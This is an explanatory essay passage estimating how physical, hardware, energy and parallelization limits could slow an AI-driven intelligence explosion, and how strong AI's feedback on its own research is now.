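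*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given result falls. Each year, the same result takes between about a third and a tenth of the computing power it took the year before. Room for 12 orders of magnitude of improvement would last 25 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. If automated researchers made progress ten times faster, it would last between 15 months and two and a half years.

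The fixed hardware may lower the ceiling, though. Much of the past progress in algorithms has helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, an AI's capability is

min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of its algorithms and T the computing power used to train it. If T stays at 1,000, raising A from 1 to 1,000 raises capability from a thousand to a million, and improving A any further achieves nothing until someone adds hardware.

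The same evidence also has a more hopeful reading. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit ever larger computers because they expected to have them, and they might have found different ones if hardware had been fixed. Nobody has settled this question, and it matters far more to a software-only takeoff than any physical limit does.

### Better chips

AI could also design more efficient chips. At the historical pace of improvement, the present kind of transistor would reach its efficiency ceiling in about 21 years, and chips would reach the Landauer limit in about 58. Progress ten times faster would shorten these times to about two and six years, but only if factories could keep up with the designs.

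Progress beyond the first ceiling would need a new kind of device. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that almost nobody has studied how long such inventions would take. Some writers expect that within a year or two of automating research, AI will develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft. Epoch AI finds it quite plausible that AI would soon far surpass human experts, but questions whether a shortage of skilled researchers is the main thing holding such technologies back.

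Epoch AI proposes choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do and how many copies are running, and then estimating the time and resources needed. It gives examples of early calculations that proved right. In 1903, for instance, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out that liquid fuel could take a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket got there. This suggests that physics can establish what is possible well in advance, but also that much work can remain after the theory is done. Nobody knows how much of those 41 years automated researchers would have saved.

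### More chips and more power

If the power used by AI doubled every year, it would grow a hundredfold in about seven years, reaching 10–30% of present electricity. It would reach Forethought's ceiling for the Earth, an increase of five orders of magnitude, in about 17 years, and the Sun's whole output after another 30.

AI hardware is growing faster than that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that global AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold each year. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, AI's power use has to grow about 2.5-fold a year, which would make it a hundred times larger in about five years. But the International Energy Agency expects the total electricity use of data centres to at most double by 2030. If that forecast is right, either computing growth has to slow or efficiency has to improve much faster than it has so far. These constraints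 would apply about three orders of magnitude below the Earth's ceiling.

The result is similar for training runs. Forethought's unrounded figures leave room for 6.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of growth from better chips and 5.5 from more chips, or 12 in total. According to Epoch, the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Twelve OOMs would last about 17 years at fivefold growth and 20 at fourfold. Current transistor types would allow only about 7.8 OOMs, enough for 11 years at fivefold growth. A single run could grow for somewhat longer by using a larger share of the world's chips, but money would probably run out first.

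Robots could make the Earth's ceiling matter much sooner. Epoch AI cites work by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour and found that the system could double in size within weeks. If each doubling took four weeks, 17 doublings would take about 16 months, and serious warming would begin several doublings before the last one. Nobody has built such a system, and the calculation leaves out the chips that would use the power. But this is the one plausible case in which a physical limit would bind during a takeoff lasting only a year or two.

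### Would the Landauer limit prevent a fast takeoff?

The Landauer limit plays a much larger role in one argument from online debates. Under the scaling laws for language models, each further improvement in performance takes many times more training computation than the last. The argument is that, because every erased bit releases some heat, a slightly superhuman AI couldn't become vastly more intelligent in a few hours or weeks just by thinking. It would have to obtain more energy in the physical world, which would take years. The argument's proponent accepted that it would fail if practical reversible or quantum computers existed, but doubted that anyone would build them before 2100.

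The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the physics was the most reliable but least important part of this argument. Multiplying Lloyd's limit for one kilogram by the mass of the Earth gives about 3 × 10^75 operations per second, 57 orders of magnitude more than the fastest computers of the time. Gwern saw no reason to think that even 20 of those orders of magnitude would be too few to transform the economy and AI research. A takeoff that lasted a week instead of a day would still be an intelligence explosion.

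The proponent correctly objected that Lloyd's limit is the wrong one for computers that erase information. A fairer calculation multiplies all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, 1.2 × 10^17 watts, by the Landauer ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, which gives 3.6 × 10^36 FLOP per second. That is 39 orders of magnitude below Gwern's figure but still 18 above the computers in the comparison. Gwern's reply still holds, because it already allowed for a gap of only 20.

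The argument's physics is sound for ordinary computers, but its other premises are weaker. Present chips are so far from the Landauer limit that an AI with better chips could do far more computing with the same energy. A scaling law also describes only one training method, and a better method could reach the same performance with fewer operations, as has been happening every year.

The remaining premise, that the physical world changes slowly, is the strongest. An AI that needed a thousand times more computing power next month would almost certainly not get it, because nobody could build the factories, data centres and power stations in time. That would be true even if erasing a bit took no energy, so the argument depends on construction times and not on the Landauer limit.

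Gwern's reply is convincing about the Landauer limit, but other physical limits could still be tight enough to matter. If solar power could double every few weeks, the Earth's supply of sunlight would become a constraint within two years.

### What would slow a takeoff first

At present rates of progress, the main constraints would appear in roughly this order:

| Constraint | When it matters | Kind of takeoff it slows |
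|---|---|---|
| Experiments and training runs that must happen in sequence | Immediately | All |
| Computing power for experiments | Immediately | Mainly software-only |
| Designing and making a new chip | About 20 months for OpenAI's Jalapeño | Better chips |
| Building a data centre | About two years | More chips |
| Electricity supply and grid connections | Within about five years | More chips |
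| Latency in a three-month training run | Early 2030s | Very large training runs |
| The Earth's power ceiling | 17 years, if AI's power use doubles yearly | More chips |
| The ceiling for present transistors | About 21 years | Better chips |
| The Landauer limit | About 58 years | Better chips |

Faster research would move the last few rows forward, but it would probably shorten the construction times in the middle rows less. Some obstacles to construction are political. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that local opposition led American developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

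A software-only takeoff doesn't require new factories or power stations, but it still needs experiments. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and the rest on final training runs. Millions of automated researchers would have to share the existing chips. If they could make up for fewer experiments by choosing better ones, the shortage might not matter much. Economists have tried to measure this from how AI companies divided their spending between researchers and computing, but the results were inconclusive.

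*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* describes a hypothetical AI company with the same total computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many more and much faster researchers to make much more, while anyone who thinks it would do almost as well should expect automation to help only a little. The comparison can show whether someone's views are consistent, but it doesn't measure how much automation would speed up progress.

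Even with unlimited chips, some steps have to wait for others. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. Economic models of takeoff, however, usually assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

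Trying every possible model at once wouldn't help either. A model with 10 trillion parameters of one bit each has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Trammell calculates that with today's storage, light would take vastly longer than the age of the universe to cross a memory that held them all.

Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Better tools raise this ceiling. An accurate simulator would let the robot factory test many changes at once, for example, and software that coordinates AI agents already lets one project use more of them. What happens next depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

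- If it rises at least as fast as the number of automated researchers, it makes no difference.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the number of researchers, an intelligence explosion still happens, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, progress may be faster than today without accelerating indefinitely.

Nobody knows which case applies. Copies of an AI can share code and results without years of training, so the ceiling might jump when AI takes over research. But the copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when the added agents start duplicating work.

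*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats delay similarly. Its model has three main quantities: how much a more capable AI raises research productivity, how much harder each improvement becomes, and how long an improvement takes to feed back into research. That delay could be days for a software change but is more than a year for a new chip.

### How strong the feedback is now

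All of these limits on speed matter less if AI isn't yet accelerating its own progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the most explicit test so far. Progress becomes self-sustaining, meaning that it would keep accelerating without extra people or computing power, if

(return to research) × (research gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1.

The first factor is the ratio of growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1. The third is about 6.5 when capability is measured with Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

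When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold, which would have required a ninefold gain in productivity.

The paper calls this a rough calculation, and its result could easily be reversed. Engineers probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure may be below 9%. But because the figure is an average, any recent increase would be obscured. The threshold is just as uncertain. The highest estimate the paper cites is that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% and the feedback is already strong enough.

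Other evidence from 2026 shows automation advancing quickly. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that AI completed 26% of the company's AI research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper also mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*.

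These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only 1.35 times faster, by Amdahl's law. The authors think the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. But according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion.

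Two of the economics paper's authors, writing for the AI testing organisation METR (2026), list several possible bottlenecks, including data, computing power and experiments. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Any such acceleration will probably begin in software. At ten times the present pace, software progress could use up Forethought's 12 orders of magnitude in two and a half years or less. By then, a chip designed at the start would have been in use for less than a year.
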